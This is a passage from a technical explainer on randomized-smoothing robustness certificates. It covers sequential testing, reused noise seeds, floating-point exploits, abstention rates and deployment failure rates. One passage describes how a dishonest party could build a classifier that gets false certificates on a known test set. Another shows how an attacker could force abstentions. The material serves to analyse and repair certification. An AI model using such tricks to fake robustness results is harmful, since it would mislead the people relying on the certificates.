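For example, suppose an input lies exactly at the threshold for some radius. A user tests it with 10,000 samples at level 0.001. If it fails, the user draws another 10,000 and tests all 20,000 at the same level. The first test gives a false certificate in 0.1% of cases, and the second raises the total to about 0.18%. The total is below 0.2% only because the second test reuses the first 10,000 samples.

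A user who tests after every vote, with no limit on the number of votes, is certain to get a false certificate at this input eventually. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the observed share will at some point exceed the true probability by more than any fixed number of standard errors.

The stated α can become invalid if the votes in the final test determine when that test ends. The sample size can still be chosen using a separate pilot batch, as long as the final bound uses only fresh samples.

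Horváth and colleagues (2022) allow for this by certifying in stages. As Voráček describes it, they fix a radius and try to certify it with 100 samples, then 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000, moving to the next stage only if the current one fails. Each of the four stages runs at level α/4, so by the union bound the total error probability is at most α.

Dividing α makes certification only slightly harder here. At σ = 1 and radius 0.5, an input needs 85 of the first 100 votes instead of 84. The large gaps between stages have a bigger effect, because an input that needs 1,100 samples can't be certified until the stage with 10,000. If the last stage fails, the scheme abstains, and the user has no α left for testing with further samples.

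### Confidence sequences

Voráček replaces the stages with a confidence sequence, which gives an interval for p_A after every sample. With probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain the true value. A user can therefore look at the votes at any time, stop for any reason, and decide on the radius afterwards.

One way to build such a sequence is to divide α among infinitely many tests. The simplest schedule tests after every sample, using level α/(t(t + 1)) after sample t. These levels add up to α, but they shrink so fast that the bound becomes loose. With α = 0.001, the level after 131,072 samples is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the bound lies 7.4 standard errors below the observed share, compared with 3.1 for a single test at α.

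Voráček's schedule tests only when the number of samples is a power of two. At t = 2ᵏ, the level is

α_t = α/(k(k + 1)).

These levels also add up to α, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and all the terms after the first cancel. But at 131,072 samples, which is 2¹⁷, the level is α/306, and the bound is only 4.5 standard errors below the observed share. Between tests, the last interval still applies. It uses at least half of the samples drawn so far, so it is wider than necessary by only a constant factor. In his experiments, Voráček tested more often, whenever the number of samples had grown by 10%.

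Being able to stop at any time still means using more samples on hard inputs. Since 4.5 standard errors is about 1.5 times 3.1, an input that needs 131,072 samples under this schedule would need only about half as many in a single test of the right size. The procedure uses fewer samples on easy inputs, where it stops early.

The other construction uses an imaginary betting game. Choose a candidate value p for the probability that a noisy copy falls in the guessed class. Before each sample, a gambler divides all of their money between "falls in the class" and "does not". A correct bet on the class pays 1/p times the stake, and a correct bet against it pays 1/(1 − p) times the stake. If the gambler puts a share q on the class and the true probability is p, the expected factor by which their money changes is

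p · (q/p) + (1 − p) · ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = 1.

The game is therefore fair whatever q is. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with 1 unit and cannot go into debt has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α units. So if the gambler's money reaches 1,000 units, one can reject p at α = 0.001. The inequality covers the whole game, so checking after every sample does not raise the probability of wrongly rejecting p above α.

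The gambler's money would grow fastest if q equaled the true probability. That probability is unknown, so Voráček estimates it as (H + 1/2)/(t + 1), where H is the number of votes for the class among the t samples so far. The added 1/2 keeps the gambler from staking everything on one outcome and going bankrupt. Each p has its own game, but the stakes do not depend on p, so a program can record the votes once and compute the result for any p. The values of p that are not rejected always form an interval.

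For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 requires p_A to be above Φ(0.5), or 0.6915. Suppose every vote goes to the guessed class. In the game for p = 0.6915, the first stake is split evenly, so the money falls to 0.72 units after one vote. It then grows as the estimate rises, and passes 1,000 units at the 25th vote. The table compares the number of unanimous votes each method needs at α = 0.001.

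| Method | Unanimous votes needed |
|---|---|
| One test, with the sample size fixed in advance | 19 |
| Betting | 25 |
| Union bound at powers of two | 32 |
| Four stages | 100 |

Voráček compared the three adaptive methods on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1. He measured the average number of samples needed to decide whether an image can be certified at a given radius, then repeated the experiment after retraining the network.

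| Average samples per image | Four stages | Union bound | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| Radius 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| Radius 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |
| Radius 0.5, retrained network | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 |
| Radius 1.25, retrained network | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 |
| Radius 2, retrained network | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 |

At radius 0.5, betting used about a quarter as many samples as the staged scheme on the first network and just over half as many on the retrained one, so its advantage depends heavily on how many images lie close to the threshold. Betting usually did slightly better than the union bound, although in theory its intervals shrink more slowly as the number of samples grows.

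All three methods use far fewer than 100,000 samples because they answer a yes-or-no question about one radius. Finding the largest radius for each image takes many more samples. In another test, both confidence sequences needed almost 200,000 samples per image on average to narrow the interval for p_A to a width of 0.01.

### Inputs chosen after the noise

If a program resets its random number generator to the same seed for every image, anyone who knows the seed can predict the noise, and the vote count becomes a fixed function of the image. An attacker can compute that count for many candidate images, estimate each one's true p_A with fresh noise, and submit one for which the known noise gives too high a bound. Proposition 2 does not cover this image, because the attacker chose it after the noise was drawn.

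If each candidate has a 0.1% chance of an overestimate and the errors are roughly independent, a search through 1,000 candidates finds at least one overestimate about 63% of the time. At the 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image that Cohen and colleagues report, this would take about four hours. Blind search would find only tiny errors. At p_A = 0.9, the worst of 1,000 candidates would typically have a bound about 0.0001 too high. A search that used the network's gradients might find larger errors, and α does not limit their size.

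Someone who can choose the classifier after seeing the noise could build an f that returns one class at exactly the noisy copies that CERTIFY will generate for a test image, and another class everywhere else. All 100,000 votes would go to the first class, although its true probability is zero.

Voráček and Hein recommend reusing one set of noise vectors for a whole test set to save time. Each certificate remains valid if the images were collected without knowledge of the noise. Reusing noise would be unsafe in a service that accepts images from strangers, which would need to draw fresh noise after each image arrives. Keeping the seed secret is weaker protection if the service returns radii, because an attacker can submit many variants and keep the one with the largest radius. An attacker may still get a lucky result this way with fresh noise, but a second run on the same image would probably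 expose it, whereas a second run with reused noise would repeat the error.

Even fresh noise normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, which computes its output from a seed by a fixed rule, so strictly speaking α is not a probability over true randomness. Voráček and Hein suggest using a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true random numbers noticeably better than by guessing. If p_low exceeded the true p_A noticeably more often than α allows for a fixed input, checking whether it did would distinguish the generator's output from true random numbers, so this cannot happen. This argument requires the seed to be random and unknown to whoever chooses the input.

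### When the arithmetic does not match the theorem

The robustness theorem is about real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. The usual single-precision format keeps about seven significant decimal digits and rounds the result of every addition. Adding different noise values to a pixel value can therefore give the same sum, and there are some sums that no noise value produces. In a toy eight-bit format, for instance, 6.5 + 4.5 and 6.5 + 4.75 both round to 11, and no number in the format gives 2.125 when added to 6.5, although the format can represent 2.125.

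Voráček and Hein use this to build a classifier that tests whether a noisy value z came from a chosen pixel value a. It subtracts a from z, adds a back, and returns class 1 if the result is exactly z. With real numbers, the result would always equal z. On a computer, the test almost always succeeds if z came from adding noise to a, and often fails otherwise.

They set a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5. Nearly all noisy copies of a pass the test, so with 100,000 samples the standard procedure certifies class 1 within a radius of 1.9. But only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 pass, so the smoothed classifier returns the other class at 0, which is 0.82 from a. Bad luck in the sampling did not cause this false certificate. The votes give a good estimate of how often the program returns class 1 at a, but the theorem no longer connects that frequency to the smoothed classifier's output at nearby points, so lowering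 α or drawing more samples would not help.

The theorem relies on the overlap between the noise around x and the noise around x + δ. In images, rounding can almost eliminate this overlap. Voráček and Hein found that changing a pixel by two brightness steps out of 255 can leave at most a 99% chance that a noisy value from the old pixel could also have come from the new one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If half of them change this way, the chance that a noisy copy of the first image could also have come from the second is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million. A classifier that can detect the difference may treat the two images completely differently.

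They applied this idea to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with the ten classes merged into two. Their classifier has a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3, yet every image has an adversarial example within distance 1. They also describe how a dishonest company could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network. The combined model would work normally on new images but receive false certificates on a test set the company knew in advance.

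Rounding the noisy image to a coarser grid before passing it to f removes most of the problem. If the computer's errors are around 10⁻⁸ and the grid has steps of about 10⁻², few values lie close enough to a rounding boundary for the errors to matter. But an ImageNet image has 150,528 values, and Voráček and Hein estimate that about 14% of its noisy copies would have at least one value that close to a boundary. The program that generates the Gaussian noise also makes rounding errors, which nobody has bounded.

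Their full repair never adds Gaussian noise to the image at all. It works as follows for images with 256 brightness levels.

1. Define a new base classifier that rounds its input to the nearest brightness level, on a scale extended in both directions to make room for noise, and then applies f. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it holds for this one.
2. Use high-precision arithmetic to compute the probability that a pixel with Gaussian noise would round to each level.
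3. Draw random 64-bit integers and use these probabilities to convert them directly into rounded noise.
4. If an integer falls exactly on the boundary between two levels, count that sample as a vote against the class being certified.

The only assumption about randomness is access to fair coin flips. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the chance that at least one value falls on a boundary is below 4 in a million. In the example with a = 210/255, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, less than the distance of 0.82 to the point where the class changes.

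On ordinary networks, the repair changed certified accuracy by at most about one percentage point in either direction. Rounding errors therefore probably don't distort the published results of honest researchers, although no proof rules this out for a particular network. With reused noise, the repair adds almost no time. With fresh noise for every image, certification time rises from about 10 to 32 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from about 9 to 129 seconds on ImageNet with 10,000 samples. A service that needs both sound arithmetic and protection against chosen inputs would have to accept the longer certification time or generate the noise faster.

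Jin and colleagues had already reported floating-point attacks on smoothed classifiers in 2022, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce their result and suspect sampling error. Jin and colleagues seem to have determined the smoothed classifier's prediction on an altered image by simple majority vote, without checking that the lead was statistically significant. They also refined the perturbation over many attempts, evaluating the classifier each time. With enough attempts near a tie, one will appear to change the class by chance, just as repeated runs of CERTIFY eventually produce a false certificate. Voráček and Hein argue that their repair would stop the attack if it does work.

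## How are abstentions counted, and what happens to them under attack?

When the votes at an input are nearly tied, a sound procedure abstains. α limits how often it gives a wrong answer, but abstentions have no such limit. Published scores therefore depend on how researchers count abstentions, and an attacker can cause more of them.

α limits the probability that PREDICT returns a class other than g's, not the probability that it abstains. Fischer and colleagues mix up the two events when they write in their summary that PREDICT abstains with probability at most α and otherwise returns g's class. When Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with α = 0.001 and 100 samples, it abstained on 12% of the images.

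### How PREDICT decides

PREDICT returns a class without a radius, so it only has to find out which class leads. It works as follows.

1. Draw n samples of noise, run f on the noisy copies and count the classes.
2. Keep the two largest counts, n_A and n_B, and ignore the others.
3. Compute the probability that n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as n_A to n_B. This is the p-value of a two-sided binomial test.
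4. If the p-value is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

The test is two-sided because the votes determine the leading class, so a sufficiently uneven split in either direction produces an answer. With two classes, 100 samples and α = 0.001, a split of 67 to 33 is enough for an answer, but 66 to 34 is not. The leader needs 553 votes with 1,000 samples and about 5,166 with 10,000.

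Proposition 1 of Cohen and colleagues states that, for every input x,

P_{ε₁,…,ε_n}[PREDICT returns a class other than g(x)] ≤ α.

For PREDICT to return a wrong class, that class must lead the vote and its lead must be significant. The probability of both is

P(a wrong class leads) × P(the lead is significant | a wrong class leads).

The first factor is at most 1, and a theorem by Hung and Fithian limits the second to α. With only two classes, the first factor is at most 1/2, so the error probability is at most α/2.

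As with CERTIFY, α does not limit the share of PREDICT's answers that are wrong. Near an exact tie between two classes, PREDICT rarely answers, and almost half of its answers are wrong.

Lowering α makes abstentions more common. If the top class has probability 0.7 and one other class has the rest, PREDICT with 100 samples abstains in about 22% of runs at α = 0.001 and about 84% at α = 10⁻⁶, where the leading class needs 75 votes. Drawing more samples reduces abstentions at the same α, unless the top two classes are equally likely.

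### One experiment, three scores

Cohen and colleagues measured PREDICT on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The first three columns of percentages in the table are their results, and the last two follow from them. (The text of their appendix gives an abstention rate of 4% for 10,000 samples, but their table and the main text both give 1%.)

| Samples | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answered | Correct or abstained |
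|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 73.9% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | 70.8% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 69.7% | 70% |

With 100 samples, one could accurately describe the same experiment as having 65% accuracy, 74% accuracy on the inputs that received an answer, or a 23% error rate.

Counting only answered images reverses the ranking of sample sizes. As the number of samples increases from 100 to 10,000, accuracy rises from 65% to 69% among all images but falls from 74% to 70% among answered images. It falls because PREDICT abstains mostly on hard images. The extra samples turn 11 percentage points of abstentions into answers, of which about 4 points are correct and 7 are wrong. Cohen and colleagues conclude that using only 100 samples loses little accuracy, since g was wrong on most of the images that PREDICT abstained on.

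A classifier can raise its accuracy on the inputs it answers by abstaining on every difficult input, and it can reach an error rate of zero by abstaining on everything. Abstaining cannot raise the share of all inputs that it classifies correctly. Accuracy on answered inputs is still useful to someone who will see only the answers, provided the abstention rate is reported with it.

### Certified accuracy at radius zero

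Approximate certified accuracy is a fraction of all test inputs, so an abstention counts as a failure, as does a correct class with too small a radius. For the ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy is 67% at radius 0 and 49% at radius 0.5. Of the 51% of inputs that fail at radius 0.5, 18 percentage points are therefore correct certificates with smaller radii. The other 33 points are wrong classes and abstentions, which the published figure does not separate.

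Cohen and colleagues equate certified accuracy at radius 0 with the ordinary accuracy of g. The two differ because CERTIFY's shortcut for p_B requires one class to have a majority, whereas g returns the most common class even without one. If f returns the correct class for 45% of the noisy copies and the next most common class for 20%, g is correct and PREDICT will almost certainly return that class after 10,000 samples, but CERTIFY will almost always abstain, however many samples it draws.

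This is how CERTIFY can score 67% at radius 0 with 100,000 samples while PREDICT scores 69% with only 10,000. The gap is weak evidence by itself, because the 67% comes from 500 images and has a standard error of about two points.

*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) re-examines the evaluations by Cohen and colleagues and splits the results at radius 0 into correct predictions, misclassifications and abstentions. It concludes that abstentions may reduce accuracy even more than misclassifications do.

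Abstention rates for PREDICT and CERTIFY are not interchangeable either. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports lower abstention rates for its own models than for those of Cohen and colleagues at every radius it compares. It uses CERTIFY's rates for both, noting that Cohen and colleagues had published PREDICT's, which tend to be lower.

### Abstentions in recent work

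Reporting the abstention rate separately can change how a result is explained. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, certifies language models that label descriptions of network traffic as benign or as an attack. An attacker can choose some features of the traffic, such as packet sizes, but not others, such as the number of bytes the remote server sends back. Li adds noise only to the features the attacker controls and compares this with adding noise to all of them.

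The gap in certified accuracy reaches 72 percentage points. The abstention rates show that, with noise on every feature, the models often abstain rather than mislabel traffic. They abstain on up to 68% of inputs, compared with 8% for the restricted noise on the same dataset. Li attributes most of the gap to a mismatch in training, because the models had seen noise only on the controllable features. When the comparison model trains on the kind of noise used to certify it, the gap on that dataset shrinks to between 4 and 19 points.

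Li uses only 200 samples per input because each one requires running a language model. With so few samples, CERTIFY abstains unless the top class gets at least 123 votes, or 61.5%. A class with a true probability of 58% would fail to get a certificate about four times in five, but would almost always get one with 100,000 samples. Some of the abstentions may therefore be due to the small sample rather than the model.

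Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use smoothing in *Robust Privacy* to hide details of a user's input. If the prediction is the same throughout a neighbourhood, somebody who sees it cannot tell which input in that neighbourhood produced it. They count queries without a certificate as abstentions and warn that leaving these out would overstate the guarantee. When they test attacks, they make the system return a label every time, because a refusal can look like successful protection. Under those conditions, smoothing reduced the success rate of a face-reconstruction attack from 73% to 4%.

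### Discarding votes instead of inputs

Some systems abstain earlier, discarding noisy copies on which f is not confident and counting only the remaining votes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can make a radius invalid even with no sampling error.

Suppose a filter discards nine out of ten noisy copies, and one class gets 90% of the remaining votes. That class then has votes from 9% of all copies. The robustness theorem limits how fast this 9% can change as the input moves, because the 9% is the probability that a copy with Gaussian noise falls in a fixed region. The theorem does not limit the 90% in the same way, because the share of copies that survive the filter also changes.

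At σ = 0.5, putting 0.9 into the usual formula gives a radius of 0.64. If the remaining 1% of all copies goes to a single rival, the full formula with probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 gives 0.25. The filtered classifier makes the same prediction either way, because dividing both counts by the number of survivors does not change which is larger.

Khilji and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example with σ = 1. The filter keeps a noisy copy only if f's confidence is above 90%. This happens below −1, where f returns class 0, and above 1, where it returns class 1. At the input −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the surviving votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the filtered classifier changes its answer at 0, which is 0.1 away. Counting all copies gives probabilities of 0.184 for class 0 and 0.136 for class 1, and the full formula then gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

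The usual formula remains valid for surviving votes if the retained region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A confidence filter often retains a separate region for each class and discards the uncertain area between them, as in this example. Khilji and colleagues also found that labels changed inside the supposed radii of AuditVotes, a published system with a confidence filter. Their main remedy is to count discarded copies in the denominator, which requires no additional runs of the model.

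### The certificate covers g, but a running system samples

Cohen and colleagues measured abstention rates on unaltered images. An attacked input is harder for PREDICT to classify, even inside the certified radius. The certificate is about g, which nobody can run exactly, so a running system has to sample noise around the input it receives, x + δ, where the vote may be much closer than at x.

Take the earlier example with σ = 0.5, in which 90,000 of 100,000 votes gave a lower bound of 0.897 and a radius of 0.63. At a perturbation of length 0.6, the theorem guarantees the top class a probability of at least

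Φ(1.265 − 0.6/0.5) = 0.526.

The class still has a majority, so g returns it and the certificate is true. But PREDICT with 100 samples needs 67 votes to return the class, which gets only about 53 on average. If there are two classes, PREDICT abstains in 99.7% of runs. The table gives its abstention rates at several distances, assuming that the class keeps only the guaranteed probability.

| Length of perturbation | Top-class probability | Abstains, 100 samples | Abstains, 1,000 samples | Abstains, 10,000 samples |
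|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 74.7% | 3% | almost never | almost never |
| 0.50 | 60.4% | 89% | 0.04% | almost never |
| 0.60 | 52.6% | 99.7% | 95% | 3% |
| 0.63 | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

For a linear classifier, these are the actual rates when the perturbation points straight at the boundary. A neural network may lose fewer votes, and with more than two classes, the remaining votes may be split among the other classes, making the lead easier to establish. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker could force PREDICT to abstain in this way. Their attacks were designed to change the predicted class, so they don't show how easily an attacker could force abstentions on a real network.

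The two guarantees do combine to limit wrong answers. Suppose CERTIFY issues a certificate for x, an attacker then chooses a perturbation shorter than R, and PREDICT draws fresh noise around the altered input. PREDICT can return a class other than the certified one only if the certificate is false or PREDICT disagrees with g, so by the union bound this happens with probability at most 2α, or 0.2%. Otherwise, PREDICT returns the certified class or abstains.

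Repeated attempts weaken this protection. A single certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, but each call to PREDICT carries a new risk of error. With two classes and 100 samples, a perturbation that brings the vote almost to a tie makes PREDICT return the wrong class in about 0.04% of calls. An attacker who submits 1,000 such inputs has about a 35% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

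Rerunning PREDICT until it returns an answer can turn an abstention into a wrong answer. With 100 samples per run, the eventual answer is wrong about 2.4% of the time at length 0.6 and about 43% of the time at length 0.63. At length 0.6, getting an answer would take about 400 runs on average, or 40,000 samples. A single run with that many samples would almost always return the right class.

### Certifying a margin

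Cohen and colleagues suggest a remedy, which is to certify a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a clear lead. They leave the details open, but for two classes the calculation is short. Let q be the probability that the top class must have for PREDICT to return it in 99% of runs. The lower bound on its probability at distance r is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_low) − r/σ), and setting this equal to q gives

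r = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_low) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With q = 1/2, this is the ordinary certified radius. For the example with a radius of 0.632, at α = 0.001, the results are:

| Samples used by PREDICT | Required probability q | Radius with a 99% answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76.7% | 0.268 |
| 1,000 | 58.9% | 0.520 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 0.597 |
| 100,000 | 50.9% | 0.621 |

The margin shortens every radius by the same amount, σΦ⁻¹(q), so we can read its effect on certified accuracy from a published curve. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy is 46% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. If PREDICT uses 100 samples, the margin shortens each radius by 0.36, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 falls from 46% to roughly 39%. With 10,000 samples, each radius shrinks by only 0.035, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 stays above 45%.

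A system could instead keep the full radius and draw more samples whenever the vote is close, using a confidence sequence to keep α valid. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the lead. At length 0.63 in the example, even a test with a fixed sample size would need about two million samples to answer 99% of the time. At the speed Cohen and colleagues report for ImageNet, that would take nearly an hour per image. This approach makes it harder for an attacker to force an abstention, but it lets the attacker make the system very slow.

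Replacing q with τ in the same subtraction gives the distance within which SegCertify's thresholded model is guaranteed not to abstain on a pixel. At σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, this distance is 0.15 for a pixel with a top-class probability of 0.9, slightly less than the stated radius of 0.17. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses the same threshold, and its guarantee also covers only the pixels that receive an answer.

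### When is it safe to abstain?

The harm an abstention does depends on what the system does next. If a radiologist reads every scan that a classifier declines to label, an abstention takes up the radiologist's time but need not harm the patient, as long as there are enough radiologists. At the 12% abstention rate from ImageNet, a classifier would send about 1,200 of every 10,000 images to human reviewers. An attacker who could force abstentions on another 1,000 would nearly double the reviewers' work.

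Whether an abstention should count as a failure in a deployed system depends on the application. If an intrusion detection system lets traffic through whenever the classifier abstains, an attacker can get past it by forcing an abstention instead of a wrong label. If the system blocks such traffic, the attack fails, but the system also blocks every legitimate connection on which the classifier abstains. A driverless car that has to decide immediately whether there is a pedestrian ahead may have no safe default, so an abstention there can be as bad as a wrong answer.

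Some systems avoid abstentions by always returning the class with the most votes, but Proposition 1 does not cover those answers. At length 0.6 in the example, with 100 samples, the wrong class would win about three times in ten, even though g is correct there and the certificate is true.

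## What does α say about how often a deployed system fails?

α does limit one rate in deployment, which is how often calls to CERTIFY return false certificates. Proposition 2 limits the probability of a false certificate at every input, and a probability that is at most α at every input is also at most α on average. If an input X comes from the data distribution D and CERTIFY then draws fresh noise independently of X,

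P_{X,ε}[CERTIFY returns a false certificate at X] = E_{X∼D}[P_ε[CERTIFY returns a false certificate at X]] ≤ α.

Over a million calls at α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most 1,000. If the noise is independent across calls, the number stays below about 1,100 with 99.9% probability.

The 0.1% bound holds for any input distribution D, including one that is unknown or changes from hour to hour. It also holds if an attacker chooses every input after seeing the results of earlier calls, as long as CERTIFY draws its noise after the input arrives. The bound limits wrong certificates as a share of all calls, including those that abstain, so the share of returned certificates that are wrong can be higher than 0.1%.

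False certificates cause practically no errors in a system that nobody attacks. A false certificate matters when somebody finds a perturbation within the stated radius that changes g's prediction. If CERTIFY has only slightly overestimated the radius, such a perturbation must be almost as long as the stated radius.

### Failures that α does not limit

Users care about several other failures. The table lists them with results that Cohen and colleagues published for their ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25.

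| Failure | How common it was | Limited by α? |
|---|---|---|
| g returns the wrong class, perhaps throughout a large radius | about 30% of images | no |
| The class is correct, but the certified radius is below 0.5 | 18% of images | no |
| The procedure abstains | 12% of images for PREDICT with 100 samples, 1% with 10,000 | no |
| The perturbation is longer than the certified radius R | attacks changed the prediction on 17% of correctly certified images at 1.5R and 53% at 2R | no |
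| The certificate is false | at most 0.1% of calls on average | yes |

At radius 0.5, CERTIFY failed to return a correct certificate for 51% of the test images, which is 510 times α. Lowering α would slightly raise this percentage.

The 51% is an upper bound on g's error rate when an attacker can perturb every image by up to 0.5. The actual rate under that attack could be as low as g's ordinary error rate, since g may be robust at images that CERTIFY could not certify. If nobody attacks the system, g is wrong on at most about 31% of the images. The failure rate in deployment depends on how often attackers strike and which images they choose, and neither ImageNet nor α contains that information.

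### What a claim about frequency needs

Engineers who assess conventional software start from an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply this idea to neural networks. They define the probability of misclassification per input as

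λ = ∫ 1[x causes a misclassification] · Op(x) dx,

where Op(x) is the probability density of x as the next input. Ordinary test accuracy estimates 1 − λ only if the test set represents the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues warn that this often fails, because people tend to collect training data in balanced proportions so that the network learns every class well.

The proportions of different kinds of input can matter more than anything in the certificate. For example, a classifier might have a certified accuracy at some radius of 60% on daytime photographs and 20% on nighttime ones. On a test set with equal numbers of both, its certified accuracy is 40%. If 90% of the photographs in use are taken at night, it drops to 24%, although every certificate is as trustworthy as before.

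To estimate λ, Zhao and colleagues divide the input space into cells so small that all points in a cell should have the same true label. They estimate the probability Op_i that an input falls in cell i and the misclassification rate λ_i within it, and add up the products:

λ = Σ Op_i λ_i.

Combining the variances of the estimates gives an upper confidence bound on λ. In the demonstration, the inputs are points in a square. The grid has 250 × 250 cells because the closest points with different labels are about 0.004 apart. A cell that contains both labels counts as always wrong.

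Small cells are plausible for images too. Zhao and colleagues cite a finding that, in common image datasets, the true label stays the same within a radius that is usually three to seven times the perturbation size considered in robustness studies. But splitting each of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image into two halves would produce about 10⁹²⁵ cells. Zhao and colleagues name scale and the shortage of labelled data as unsolved difficulties. For ordinary images, the practical alternative is to sample inputs from the conditions of use and measure how many fail.

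Even λ describes only the classifier. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the method to whole systems such as underwater vehicles. They identify the hazards the vehicle faces and the combinations of component failures that could cause them, then derive how reliable the classifier has to be. A rate that counts all misclassifications equally is a poor measure of safety, because labelling a red traffic light green may cause a crash, while labelling a green light red usually causes only a delay.

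Dong and colleagues also weight perturbations by how likely they are to occur in use, and their measure has the same weakness against attackers as other measures of probabilistic robustness.

### Sampling inputs adds more uncertainty than sampling noise

With 500 test images and 99.9% confidence, Theorem 6 subtracts about 1.1 percentage points from certified accuracy to allow for false certificates. The result applies only to those 500 images, and extending it to the distribution they came from requires a second deduction, because another 500 images would give a different score.

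Let s be the true share of the m test inputs at which g is correct and robust at radius r, and let θ be the same share for the whole distribution. If the inputs are independent draws from that distribution, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

θ ≥ s − √(log(1/ρ)/(2m)).

For m = 500 and ρ = 0.001, the deduction is 8.3 points, more than seven times the deduction for noise.

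| Deduction at 99.9% confidence, α = 0.001 | 500 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 50,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| For smoothing noise | 1.1 points | 0.24 points | 0.16 points |
| For the choice of inputs | 8.3 points | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |

The difference comes from the variances. The variance is at most about 0.001 for a false certificate at one input, but about 0.25 for whether a randomly drawn image has the property, when the share of images that have it is near one half. Drawing more noise at each image does not reduce the second variance. Lowering the deduction for inputs to 1.1 points would take about 29,000 images, or about 37 days of computation at 110 seconds per image.

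A union bound combines the two deductions. To keep the total error probability at 0.1%, allow 0.05% for each. The deduction for noise then becomes about 1.2 points and the one for inputs 8.7, and the 49% at radius 0.5 turns into a guaranteed 39.2% for the distribution. An exact binomial interval for the inputs would recover a little over one point. (Conformal prediction offers another way to include the inputs in the guarantee.)

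This calculation assumes a random sample. Cohen and colleagues certified every hundredth image in the ImageNet validation set, which works like a random sample if the order of the images is unrelated to their difficulty. Even then, the 39.2% applies only to photographs collected the way ImageNet's were, not to a hospital's scans or images from a car's camera.

### Testing within an operational design domain

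For vehicles and robots, engineers specify an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, describe how smoothing would fit into such an assessment:

1. Sample m representative inputs from the domain.
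2. Certify each one using n noisy copies.
3. Compare the radii with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
4. Repeat the assessment whenever the network changes.

Each assessment requires m × n runs of the network, so Seferis and colleagues ask how far one can reduce n. They approximate the expected radius by

σΦ⁻¹(p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n)),

where z depends on the confidence level. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 10 to 100 times fewer samples typically shortened the radius by about 20% at the same confidence. The loss varies with the input. Going from 100,000 samples to 1,000 costs about 12% of the radius at an input with p_A = 0.9, and 35% where all the noisy copies agree, because the ceiling drops from 3.81σ to 2.46σ. (Their version of the algorithm reuses the votes that chose the class, so its error can exceed α near a tie.)

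For a claim about frequency, it is worth using the saved runs to certify more inputs. Certifying 500 images with 100,000 samples each takes 50 million runs, and so does certifying 50,000 images with 1,000 samples each. For the ImageNet results at σ = 0.5, I estimate from the published curve that using 1,000 samples per image would lower certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by roughly 1.3 points. But using 50,000 images would shrink the deduction for the choice of inputs from 8.3 points to 0.8.

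An acceptance criterion might require that at most 0.1% of inputs in the domain lack a correct certificate at radius r. A hasty reader could mistake α for this failure rate. Showing that a system meets the criterion with 99.9% confidence would take about 6,900 randomly chosen inputs, all with correct certificates, since 0.999 multiplied by itself 6,905 times is about 0.001. The best ImageNet result so far is 74% at radius 0.5, which leaves 26% of images without a correct certificate, far above the 0.1% limit.

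### When conditions change

A sample represents only the conditions under which it was collected. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) tested smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers on images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, each at five severity levels. It measured the average certified radius, counting a misclassified image as zero. Corruptions with fine-grained patterns, such as pixel noise, reduced the average radius comparatively little. Fog, frost, snow and changes in brightness or contrast, which alter an image smoothly over large areas, cut it by more than half in the worst cases.

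All three training methods they tried had this weakness, including two that produce larger radii on clean images. It also appeared when they added simple wave patterns instead of the standard corruptions. Networks trained for robustness without certificates still classified the altered images well, so the images had not become unrecognisable. Sun, Mehra and colleagues conclude that certified models are not ready for deployment.

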